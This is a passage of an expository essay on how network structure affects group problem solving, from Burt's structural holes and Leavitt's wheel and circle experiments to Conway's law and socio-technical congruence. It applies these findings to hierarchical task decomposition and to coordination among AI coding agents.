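Here p_ij is the share of *i*'s ties, weighted by strength, that goes to *j*. With five equally strong ties, each share is 0.2. For any other contact *q* of *i*, the product p_iq p_qj is the share of *i*'s ties that goes to *q* times the share of *q*'s ties that goes to *j*. It measures how far *i* depends on *j* through *q*, and Σ_q adds these products over every *q*. Squaring the total makes one heavy dependence count for more than several light ones. The sum of c_ij over all of *i*'s contacts is *i*'s constraint.

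If a hub has five contacts who don't know one another, there are no indirect routes, so each contact contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and the hub's constraint is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Each contact is connected only to the hub, so the hub's share of that contact's ties is 1 and the contact's constraint is 1² = 1.0.

If two of the contacts, A and B, are linked, the hub still gives each of them 0.2 of its ties, but B gives half of its own ties to A, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to A's share. A therefore contributes (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09 to the hub's constraint, B contributes the same, and the other three still contribute 0.04 each. The hub's constraint rises to 0.30. A now divides its ties equally between the hub and B. Its dependence on the hub is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.5625 and its dependence on B is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so its total constraint is about 0.92.

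| Links among the five contacts | Hub | A and B | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A–B only | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| All ten pairs | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Once A and B can compare notes, the hub loses a little of its independence, because what it hears from one may repeat what it heard from the other. A and B each gain a second source, but only a slight advantage, since B's only other contact is the hub, which A already knows. If every pair were linked, the hub would be no better placed than anyone else.

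These figures count all of each contact's ties, as the network-analysis software igraph does. In his 2004 study, Burt counted only the ties within a person's immediate circle. By that rule, A would score 1.125, higher than before A met B. Burt knew his rule inflated the scores and accepted this because he was only comparing managers with one another.

### The supply-chain managers

Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In an online questionnaire, he asked each of them for the one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, and received 455 ideas. He also asked whom they had discussed the idea with, whom they most often talked to about supply-chain issues, and how often those people talked to one another.

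Two senior managers, each in charge of one of the company's largest business units, rated the ideas from 1 to 5 by how much value each could generate if well executed. They did not know who had proposed each idea. They could decline to rate an idea, and one manager said he had skipped those that were "either too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

Burt reports constraint on a scale up to 100. Ideas from managers who scored 45 or less had an average value of 2.4, and both raters dismissed 14% of them. Ideas from managers who scored 72 or more had an average value of 1.5, and both raters dismissed 43% of them. Higher-ranking and better-educated managers also had better ideas on average, but those differences disappeared when Burt controlled for constraint.

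The company rewarded brokers too. In Burt's model, a manager with a constraint of 10 has a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a constraint of 100. Among directors and vice-presidents, each extra point of constraint was associated with a salary nearly $700 lower, but in the two lowest ranks constraint had no detectable relation to pay.

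The study cannot show that bridging a hole causes people to have good ideas. Burt himself says the link between brokerage and success cannot be causal, because "Networks do not act, they are a context for action." He wants to explain how the people in those positions use what they hear. Able managers might also attract contacts in many groups and have good ideas anyway. Burt has some evidence against this explanation. Among the 114 managers who had graduated from a company leadership programme, grades did not predict the value of their ideas once he took their networks into account. But a grade is a rough measure of ability, and nobody assigned managers to networks at random.

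The raters may have favoured brokers without knowing who they were. They ran large units that had to work with others, so they might have preferred ideas from people who thought across units. Burt doubts this, but he calls his view a hunch and says only an experiment could settle the matter.

The measure also has a problem. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* simulated about 84,000 networks and found that differences in constraint mostly reflect how many contacts people have and how evenly they divide their attention, and hardly reflect whether those contacts know one another. In data on American investment banks, constraint had a correlation of 0.992 with a simpler index that ignores links between contacts. The paper takes no position on whether Burt's theory is true, but it argues that studies using constraint do not reliably support it. In the company Burt studied, directors and vice-presidents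 had 12.6 discussion partners on average and the lowest-ranking managers had 3.4, so his result may largely mean that managers who talk to more people have better ideas.

### What brokers cost everyone else

A low score on Burt's constraint formula does not show whether the broker can keep up. A broker with 100 contacts who are not connected to each other has a constraint of 0.01, which is close to ideal for the broker. That broker is also the only route between 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of people, and the formula does not include the time it takes to listen to all 100 contacts.

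Headquarters had such a position in Burt's company. He mapped 514 connections among the 89 most senior people. Only 15 of them (3%) ran directly between different business units, while 178 (35%) involved somebody at headquarters. Without the headquarters managers, the average route between two people would have grown from 3.2 steps to 5.2. (Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how well hubs cope with such a load.)

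A busy broker has to leave things out, and may leave out the wrong ones. One manager in Burt's study wanted the company to finish some programming changes that would let buyers look up budgets by part number instead of asking individual managers. One rater gave the idea the lowest score and the other refused to rate it. Burt says the idea is hard to evaluate without knowing more about the project and its computer systems. A buyer might have seen its value immediately, but buyers did not rate it. Both raters dismissed 32% of all the ideas, and no doubt many deserved it. But some of the "too local" ones may have been useful to someone in another unit whom the raters never thought of.

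The information that does get through may change on the way. Burt quotes the physician and philosopher of science Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that communicating ideas between disciplines always shifts their meaning. Burt sees this largely as a benefit, because each group that receives an idea can add something to it. The change is much less helpful when the recipient needs the original figure or the condition attached to it.

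A broker can also have a reason to keep people apart. Introducing A to B raised the hub's constraint from 0.20 to 0.30, so a manager whose pay and promotion depend on being the bridge loses some of that advantage with every introduction. The older literature calls a broker who plays people against one another the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". Burt notes that bridging holes has also been associated with success in organised crime and fraud.

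*Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (Obstfeld, 2005) contrasts this figure with the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", a broker who introduces strangers or helps people who already know each other work together in new ways. Obstfeld found that people with this inclination in a carmaker's engineering division were more involved in innovation. This is again a correlation in a single organization, but it suggests that brokers can benefit from closing holes as well as from keeping them open. Introductions may matter most after someone has an idea, because putting it into practice takes support from people who would otherwise never meet.

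Gaps between groups can persist even if nobody tries to keep them open. Most managers in Burt's study discussed their idea with close colleagues who already talked to the same people, so good ideas stayed in the group they came from. Ten months later, Burt asked the new head of supply-chain operations about 100 ideas that were among the best or came from the highest-ranking managers. As far as the head knew, only 16 of the managers had tried to win support for theirs. The company had very few links between its business units even though it paid its brokers well.

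One argument for leaving some holes open is that exploring alternatives can delay work. One programme manager told Burt that he did not want his people even thinking about alternatives. They might spend two weeks on one, he said, only to find that the existing method was 90% as good, and by then he would be behind schedule.

### Facts that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether people pool what they know when they can all talk to each other. They asked university students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

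Stasser and Titus let every member of some groups read all the facts about the candidates. In other groups, they divided the facts among the members so that the group as a whole still had all of them. In one version, each member read only two of candidate A's eight strengths but all four of his weaknesses, and all four of candidate B's strengths but only one of his weaknesses. A looked poor to each member, although the group could have discovered that he was the best by listing what they knew. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, a term that the textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias* traces to a 1988 paper by Stasser.

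The fully informed groups chose A 83% of the time. Of the 38 groups with divided facts, only seven (18%) did, and in each of those seven at least two members had preferred A from the start. In the groups whose members had all read a flattering account of B, discussion raised the share of members who preferred him from 61% to 75%. The students knew that the others might have read different things.

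Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people who know a fact, the likelier it is that one of them will bring it up. For example, if each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports their current preference. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's strengths, most of which they had already read, but hardly any more of his weaknesses, which the others could have told them.

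The candidates were fictional, so nobody in these groups had a personal stake in the outcome. But the experimenters took the descriptions away before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory. That probably made the problem worse than it would be for people with their notes in front of them.

In a later experiment, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again talked more about what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to a single member. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups clues and asked them to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when members had different clues, groups in which at least two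 people already knew each other did best.

### A parent is a broker for every pair of its children

In a strict decomposition tree, no two of a worker's contacts are linked to each other, so with equally strong ties, a worker's constraint is one divided by the number of contacts. In the thirteen-worker tree, constraint is 0.33 for the root, 0.25 for each of its children and 1.0 for each worker at the bottom. Every parent is the only link between any two of its children. A parent with three children connects three pairs, and one with 100 children, as in Ought's thought experiment, connects 4,950.

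If the parent wants only a good answer to its question and gains nothing from being the bridge, it has no reason to play its children off against each other or to hold back a fact that makes another worker look good. Most of the other effects remain, because they come from limited attention rather than self-interest. The parent can still receive more than it can read, drop a detail from one child because it doesn't know that another child needs it, or lose a condition when it rewrites an answer as part of a new question.

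Divided facts also remain a problem. If four children received the descriptions that Stasser and Titus gave their students, and each reported only which candidate it preferred, the parent would probably receive more votes for B than for A, the better candidate, even though no child had made a mistake. The parent could find the right answer by asking for every fact instead of a recommendation. This would be easier for it than for the students, because the children can still consult their text and cannot influence one another. But the parent would then have to read everything its children read, which is the work it was trying to delegate.

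The broker's advantage also survives, and the design relies on it, because the parent sees all the answers together and is supposed to combine them. But unlike the brokers Obstfeld describes, a parent in a strict tree cannot introduce two of its children when it notices that each holds half of the same answer.

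## Do groups solve problems better with a central hub or with open links?

Burt studied managers' existing networks, but laboratory researchers can design their own. From the late 1940s, psychologists put people into small groups, decided who could write to whom and compared the results. Groups with a central hub did well when the task only required someone to collect facts and send out the answer. Later experiments with harder problems gave less consistent results.

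### Five men and six symbols

Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, devised mathematical descriptions of small communication networks, and his colleague Harold Leavitt tested some of them on people. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the thesis behind his well-known 1951 article, divided 100 MIT undergraduates into groups of five. The men sat around a table with partitions between them and passed written cards through slots. By blocking some slots, Leavitt created four networks:

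- In the circle, each man could write to his two neighbours.
- The chain was a circle with one link cut, so the men at the ends had one contact each.
- In the wheel, four men could write only to the man in the centre.
- The Y was a chain that forked at one end, and the man at the fork had three contacts.

Each man had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find that symbol, and each problem ended when all five men had flipped a switch for the symbol they thought was right. Each group solved fifteen problems.

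Leavitt first calculated the fewest messages and the least time a group could need. Gathering all the information from *n* people in one place takes at least *n* − 1 messages, and telling the others the answer takes another *n* − 1, so five people need at least eight messages in any network. The minimum time depends on the network. If each person can finish one message per step, the wheel needs five steps, one for the outer men to write to the centre and four for the centre to answer them. Men in a circle can finish in three steps by swapping information with their neighbours at the same time, although this takes 14 messages. Leavitt therefore expected the circle to be the fastest, but it was not.

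| Average | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's fastest correct trial, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages a group used in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors per group in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of one's own job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups had usually settled into a routine in which the outer men sent in their information and the centre sent back the answer. The circle groups never did, and most of their members said they just sent messages until they received the answer or could work it out. The man in the centre of a wheel could also finish in fewer than the theoretical five steps by writing several answers and passing two at once. The speed advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because times varied so much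 within each network that only the fastest trials differed reliably between networks.

The men in the centre of the wheels rated their enjoyment at 97 on average, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 42.5. Circle members liked their own jobs better than wheel members did, but thought less of their groups. Leavitt also tried the chain on some graduate students he knew. The men at the ends pulled down the partitions, broke the rules by talking aloud and flipped switches at random, while the man in the middle worked efficiently and seemed quite at ease.

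Leavitt thought centrality explained these differences. He calculated a position's centrality by adding up the distances between all pairs of positions, counted in both directions, and dividing by the total distance from that position to all the others. In the wheel, the centre is one step from each of the four other men, a total of 4. Each outer man is one step from the centre and two from each of the other three, a total of 7. All the distances add up to 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, so the centre scores 32 / 4 = 8 and an outer man scores 32 / 7, or about 4.6. Everyone in the circle scores 5. The larger the gap between the most central man and the others, the more clearly the group recognised him as its leader. Leavitt suggested that people in outlying positions were less satisfied because they depended on others for the answer and had little to decide.

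### Mistakes and new ideas

The circle groups made the most errors but caught many of them. They corrected 61% of their errors before the end of the trial, compared with 37% in the chain. They also sent more messages pointing out that an answer must be wrong, an average of 4.8 per group over the fifteen trials, compared with 1.0 in both the chain and the wheel. (Correction rates for the wheel are hard to interpret, because one group misunderstood the task early on and distorted the figures.)

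A man in the circle can compare what his two neighbours tell him, while an outer man in the wheel hears only from the centre. If the centre misreads a card and sends out a wrong answer, the other four will probably flip the wrong switch too.

Leavitt also noticed that some men found a shortcut. There were only six symbols, so a man could name the one missing from his card instead of listing the five he had. Somebody used this method in two circle groups, all five chain groups, three Y groups and four wheel groups. By the end, everybody used it in both of those circle groups, but in only one chain group, one wheel group and none of the Y groups. At least one man in a wheel group suggested the shortcut and was ordered not to use it. With five groups per network, these differences could be chance, but they suggest that a hub can also block a better way of working.

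### Learning to organise

The circle groups might have done badly because their channels were unsuitable or because they never agreed on how to use them. In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon separated these possibilities by distinguishing a network's effect on how a group organises itself from its effect on how well the group does the task.

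The circle in Leavitt's experiment was a chain with one extra link, so its members could have ignored that link and picked one man to collect the information. They knew that they lacked a system. When asked how their group could improve, 17 circle members mentioned planning or organization, compared with three in the wheel and none in the Y. Yet the circle groups sent only 15 messages about how to organize future trials, a third as many as the wheel groups. Leavitt also reports that when he and Sidney Smith rewarded groups for saving messages instead of time, circle and chain groups both reached the minimum number of messages. So the circle allowed an efficient routine, but its members had to invent one, while the wheel more or less forced one on its members.

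Not every group organised itself around a hub with practice. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups with a central person used that person as a hub, but groups in which everyone could write to everyone mostly kept writing to everyone. Groups with some links missing appeared completely disorganised.

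Marvin Shaw reviewed this research in 1964 and concluded that groups with a central hub do better on simple tasks, but groups with open links tend to be faster and more accurate on complex ones. He attributed this partly to overload at the centre, which he called saturation. Finding a common symbol requires little more than comparing lists, but when a task requires calculation or judgment, the person in the centre has to do most of the thinking while also answering everyone's messages. Even on the symbol task, the man at the centre of Leavitt's wheel sent about 103 messages over the fifteen trials, while the men around him sent 26 to 30 each.

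### When everyone copies the best solution so far

Leavitt's groups knew when they had all the facts they needed. Engineers designing a machine usually don't know whether a better design exists, so they have to choose between improving their best one (exploitation) and looking for something different (exploration). A well-connected group spreads a good design quickly, but it may then stop looking for a better one.

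In a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, workers improved their solutions by small steps and copied better solutions from their contacts. Networks that spread information efficiently did worse in the long run because their workers converged on the same solution too early. Workers in slower networks kept trying different solutions for longer.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in 256 web experiments, described in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). Groups of 16 players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil fields. Mason and Watts designed the maps to reward exploration, which earlier models predicted would favour inefficient networks, but the efficient networks did better. They concluded that those models had made plausible but wrong assumptions about how people behave.

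Which network works better can depend on how members learn from each other. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that well-connected groups did better than sparsely connected ones when members adopted the solution most common among their contacts, but worse when members copied the contact with the best result. Members who wait for a solution to become common are less likely to abandon their own approach because of one contact's early success.

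Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation. They simulated 16 agents looking for the highest point on a landscape with many peaks. An agent can see the points next to it and some more distant points that its own skill reveals. When it copies, it moves to its most successful contact's position if that is higher than anything it can see. When it collaborates, it stays where it is and learns what its contacts' skills would reveal from there. For example, a doctor can adopt a colleague's diagnosis or ask the colleague to look at her patient.

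A line in which each agent had at most two contacts did better than a fully connected network when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. When fully connected agents only copied, their best solution was worse than that of agents working alone, although copying raised the average. Akçakır and colleagues recommend that well-connected groups collaborate first and copy later. Their model reproduces Lazer and Friedman's results as well as Mason and Watts's, but this does not show that Mason and Watts's players were collaborating in the model's sense.

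An experiment with data scientists supports the case for slower networks. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions to solve statistical modelling problems, and groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted only solutions better than their own, which is close to the rule in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. It is less clear how often people follow that rule when they are free to choose. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* reports that groups benefit mainly when people selectively follow others who are doing well, and that the benefit also depends on how quickly conditions change.

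Groups can also vary how often their members are in contact. In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People who always saw one another's routes did better on average than people working alone, but their groups were less likely to find the shortest one. Groups that saw one another's routes only at intervals got most of both benefits. They had time to try their own ideas, and the weaker members could still learn from the stronger ones.

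### Counting the same evidence twice

Open links also make it harder to tell how much evidence supports an opinion. If two colleagues recommend a café, but one has only heard about it from the other, their recommendations should count as one.

Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, tested whether people allow for this. Participants had to decide whether they were on a planet where two thirds of the fish were blue and one third red, or one where the proportions were reversed. They occasionally caught a fish, and they could see two other players' judgments but not what those players caught.

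If both planets are equally likely at first, one blue fish makes the blue planet twice as likely as the red one. Suppose you catch a red fish, another player catches a blue one, and a third catches no fish and repeats the second player's view. The two fish cancel out, so the chance that you are on the blue planet is 50%. If you treat the third player's opinion as another blue fish, you will put the chance at 67%.

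In the first experiment, 146 people each played with two simulated players, B and C. Some were told that C could see B's judgments. For them, C's disagreement with B suggested that C had strong evidence of its own, so the red planet was more likely. Only 34% of these participants chose red at the end. Across the whole experiment, a model that took every judgment at face value best described 48% of participants, and a model that allowed for who had seen whose judgments best described 24%.

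The next two experiments used groups of three real people. When participants knew that C could see B, the simple model fitted 62% of them and the more careful one 10%. When they had to work out who could see whom, each model fitted 29%. Each percentage is based on only 21 participants.

Fränken and colleagues nevertheless call people's simple approach surprisingly robust. In the third experiment, when C could see B, the careful model leaned towards the wrong planet because it assumed that the other players reasoned perfectly. The participants leaned slightly towards the right one on average, though fewer than half chose it.

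The kind of message people can send matters too. Zubak, Dronavalli and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed statistical inference in social interaction networks*, gave each person in groups of four a few private observations and asked them to estimate the proportion of rabbits among some animals. Groups that sent written messages one way at a time were the most accurate, followed by groups that chatted freely, then groups that shared only their numerical estimates. Someone who saw two rabbits and nothing else can write exactly that in a message, while an estimate of 100% looks the same whether it rests on two animals or nine. This may explain part of the difference, although the one-way groups took part in an earlier experiment than the others.

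### Which tasks suit which network?

A hub suits tasks where the facts are scattered but easy to combine and one person can check the result. Its advantage shrinks as the group grows, because every message passes through the same person. Leavitt's minimum of 2(*n* − 1) messages for a group of *n* people is 8 for a group of five and 200 for a group of 101.

Open links are more useful when people need one another's skills to make progress, or when mistakes are likely and someone outside the centre could notice them. They also require more messages and make people more likely to mistake repetition for confirmation. Working separately for a time suits long searches with many plausible solutions, as long as people eventually compare what they found.

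In a strict decomposition tree, a parent and its children form a wheel, and the children work in isolation from one another. This should work well for collecting facts and for trying several approaches at once. It also makes agreement between siblings easier to interpret, because neither could have heard the answer from the other, although identical copies may still make the same mistake. But the children cannot look at one another's work halfway through and then return to their own, as Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's intermittent groups did, unless the parent passes drafts between them.

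## When does the work itself require sideways communication?

Leavitt dealt the cards in his experiment, so he knew which facts had to reach whom. In an ordinary project, nobody knows this at the start. An engineer designing a pump may need to talk to the engineer designing the pipe it feeds, and they may find this out only when the parts don't fit. Researchers in software and product development have tried to work out which pairs of people need to communicate because of their work, and what happens when they don't.

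### Conway's law

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organizations design systems that copy their own communication structures. *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later gave the idea the name it is still known by, "Conway's Law", in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book about managing software projects.

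Conway's argument starts with a drawing of the system, with dots for its parts and lines for the interfaces where parts connect. A group of people designed each part. If two parts connect, the groups that designed them must have negotiated the interface, and otherwise they had nothing to negotiate. A drawing of which groups negotiated with each other therefore matches the drawing of the system, except that parts designed by the same group merge into one dot.

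One of his examples is a research organization that assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run.) The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. This is weak evidence, because the organization estimated the difficulty of each job before assigning people, and COBOL may have needed more phases as well as more people.

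The proof also has a gap, because two groups can build parts that fit together without speaking if a common superior or an existing standard settles the interface. Conway concedes in a note that his claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. But the gap doesn't affect a weaker claim in the same article, that each time a manager delegates part of a design, some alternatives become impossible to pursue because they would need links between people who now have none.

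Conway also explains that even fairly small organizations have to restrict communication to get work done, because the number of possible links grows quickly as people join. If people then communicate only along reporting lines, their designs will look like the organization chart. Conway would rather organize a design effort around the need to communicate. But that need depends on the current idea of the design, and the first idea is almost never the best, so he concludes that the organization has to stay flexible.

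### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

Some interfaces take far more negotiating than others, though Conway's argument treats them all alike. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed this with a program that makes an index by rotating lines of text. From "clouds are white" it makes "are white clouds" and "white clouds are". It then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

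Parnas divided the program into modules in two ways, with one person or group responsible for each module. The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines, the next rotates them, another sorts them and another prints them, and each uses the tables that earlier modules left in memory. In the second division, each module hides a decision from the others. Only the storage module contains the details of how the program stores the lines, and other modules get a character from it by specifying the line, word and position. Parnas then listed decisions that somebody might later want to change.

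| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each handles one step | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotated lines instead of the lines themselves | Rotating, sorting, printing | Rotating |
| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

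The middle column also shows which groups would have to talk to each other. In the first division, the groups must design the tables together, which is a large part of the job. In the second, they mainly have to agree on the names of some functions and the kind of data each one takes, so they can start working separately much earlier.

Parnas's example illustrates his method more than it tests it. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, but Parnas treats it as if it were a large project. The method also requires foresight, because the designer has to list the difficult or changeable decisions before dividing the work. Parnas himself made a mistake by specifying the order of the rotated lines, which the other modules didn't need to know. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

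He also distinguishes a clean division from a hierarchical one. A program can have neat levels and still have important decisions spread across its interfaces. Similarly, a decomposition tree is always a hierarchy, but this does not show that the parent divided the question sensibly.

### Which pairs need to talk?

Parnas's method reduces the need to communicate without measuring how much of it is left. Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and their colleagues developed a way to estimate this from a project's records. Wagstrom and Herbsleb, in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, give the formula

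CR = A × D × Aᵀ

A is a table of who works on which task, D is a table of which tasks depend on each other, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The product A × D × Aᵀ, called CR, has a row and a column for each person. If the entry for two different people is above zero, they have a coordination requirement: they need to communicate because their tasks depend on each other.

Suppose Ann looks after a company's customer database, Ben and Cara write the program that sends invoices, and Dev writes the help pages.

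| Who works on what (A) | Database | Invoices | Help pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The invoice program reads the database, and the help pages don't depend on either. Every task also counts as depending on itself, because two people who share a task have to coordinate.

| What depends on what (D) | Database | Invoices | Help pages |
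|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoices | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Help pages | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying A by D shows which tasks matter to each person. Ann's row becomes (1, 1, 0), because both her own database and the invoice program now count for her. Multiplying by Aᵀ then replaces the tasks with the people who work on them. The entry for Ann and Ben is Ann's new row multiplied by Ben's row in A, (0, 1, 0), which gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

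| Who needs to talk to whom (CR) | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the six pairs need to talk: Ann and Ben, Ann and Cara, and Ben and Cara. Congruence is the share of these required pairs who communicate. If Ben and Cara share an office, Ben has lunch with Dev, and nobody talks to Ann, then congruence is 1/3, because only Ben and Cara communicate among the required pairs. Ben's lunches with Dev don't count because their work doesn't require them to talk.

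Now suppose the company decides to show each customer's latest invoice on the help pages. Ben and Cara now need to talk to Dev, which brings the number of required pairs to five. Two of those pairs communicate, so congruence is 2/5, and the lunches have become useful. If the four were siblings in a strict decomposition tree, congruence would be zero both before and after the change, unless one also counted what their parent passed on.

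The measure does not show whether a conversation was useful, and it depends heavily on the list of dependencies. That list can be made by finding places where one file's code uses another's, but Cataldo and Herbsleb's group found that "logical dependencies" predict coordination needs more reliably. These connect files that developers tend to change together, whether or not one refers to the other. Finding them requires a history of changes, which a parent that has just received a new question doesn't have.

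### When the right people don't talk

In a study with Kathleen Carley, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that developers completed modification requests (units of work such as fixing a defect or adding a feature) significantly faster when their communication matched their coordination requirements.

Cataldo and Herbsleb's *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013) then compared two very different projects. In one, 114 developers in North America were building a new data-storage system. In the other, 380 developers in Europe and India worked on a mature software product for cars, following well-defined procedures. In both, higher congruence went with higher productivity, and gaps between required and actual coordination went with significantly more software failures.

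On paper, both companies had divided the work much as Parnas would advise, with each component belonging to a single team. Yet of the 4,170 completed requests that Cataldo and Herbsleb collected from the car project, 2,340 (56%) involved more than one team. They give several reasons why dividing a system into modules does not remove the need to coordinate. Customers' requirements become clear only gradually, and a new requirement can change the interfaces or affect many modules at once. Teams with separate modules also talk to each other less, which makes it harder for them to understand one another when an interface changes. Some teams overestimate how independent they are and discover the problem when they try to put the parts together.

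These are correlations. Experienced developers may both know whom to ask and work faster, and chat logs don't record what two people settled in a corridor. Still, the pattern appeared in both a young company and a mature one, so it is less likely to come from one firm's habits.

Makers of physical products have the same problem. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, compared the design interfaces of an aircraft engine with the communication between the teams that designed it. Such a comparison reveals missed interfaces, where two parts depend on each other but their teams don't discuss it. Sosa and colleagues argue that communication habits in an established organization reflect the existing design, which helps people produce another engine of the same kind but hinders them when the architecture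 is new. A later study, *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, made a similar comparison at a major car company and judged quality by warranty repairs. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite research on aircraft engines and cars as evidence that such mismatches harm quality.

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examines the relationship between organization and faults in Windows Vista. It describes each binary (compiled program file) by the people who worked on it, for example by how many engineers had edited it and how many of those had since left the company. These measures identified failure-prone binaries significantly better than traditional ones such as code complexity, frequency of change and test coverage. The result fits the idea that people from distant parts of a company coordinate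 badly, but the study did not observe how they communicated. Binaries that many groups have to edit may also fail more often because they are unusually difficult.

### Do products mirror organizations?

Management researchers call a broader version of Conway's law the mirroring hypothesis. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) defines it as the prediction that ties between people, such as communication, a shared location or a common employer, will correspond to the technical dependencies in their work. Colfer and Baldwin regard mirroring as a way to save scarce attention.

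MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested the hypothesis on matched pairs of software products in their 2008 working paper, *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*. One product in each pair came from a tightly knit organization, typically a commercial firm, and the other from a much looser one, such as an open-source community. The looser organization's product was significantly more modular in every pair. The two products in a pair differed by up to a factor of eight in the potential for a change in one component to spread to others.

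People who can't easily talk to each other therefore seem to build things with fewer connections. But the modularity could come first, because volunteers scattered around the world can contribute only to a program that is already modular. If Conway is right that communication shapes design, workers in a strict tree will tend to produce answers whose parts hardly affect one another, even when the question calls for parts that do.

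The 2010 version of Colfer and Baldwin's review found that 69% of 102 studies supported the hypothesis. Support was strongest within single firms, weaker across firms and weakest in open collaborative projects. The 2016 version covers 142 studies. A match between organization and product does not show that the match improved the product, and counting studies gives a small case study the same weight as a large one.

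Colfer and Baldwin explain the exceptions to mirroring by what they call actionable transparency, meaning that contributors can see the design as it develops and act on what they see. An open-source programmer who wants to know how another module behaves can read its code and adjust her own without messaging whoever wrote it. In a strict decomposition tree, siblings can neither message each other nor see each other's work.

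### Code written by AI agents

Software teams now include coding agents, language-model systems that write and edit code on their own. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that these agents already submit millions of proposed changes, and that large studies find they work faster than people but their changes are accepted less often. Sarkar attributes the lower acceptance rate partly to how agents divide work and interfere with one another before submitting it. He built a shared record where agents claim tasks and log what they do. With it, the share of work that duplicated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. However, he was testing his own tool, and duplication is probably the easiest coordination problem to solve, because an agent only needs to know that someone else has taken the task.

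Working out how two tasks affect each other is harder. *CooperBench: Why Coding Agents Cannot be Your Teammates Yet* (2026) tests agents that work on separate copies of the same code, which are then merged. The agents could message each other throughout, but in early versions many did not start coordinating until they had begun writing code. Most coordinated during planning once the instructions explained that their copies would be merged. Requiring them to tell each other exact line numbers also significantly reduced conflicts. Agents have improved quickly since January 2026, so newer ones may need less of this advice.

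Messages are only one way to coordinate. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) also distinguishes when each agent acts, what it can see of the others' work, and how someone combines the results. If the second agent starts after the first has finished and can read its code, it may not need to ask anything, but then the two can't work at the same time.

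*The Specification Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that varies only how complete the agents' shared specification is. The specification there plays the role that communication plays in Conway's law. If it covers everything one agent needs to know about another's part, the two don't need to discuss it.

### Interfaces that a parent can foresee

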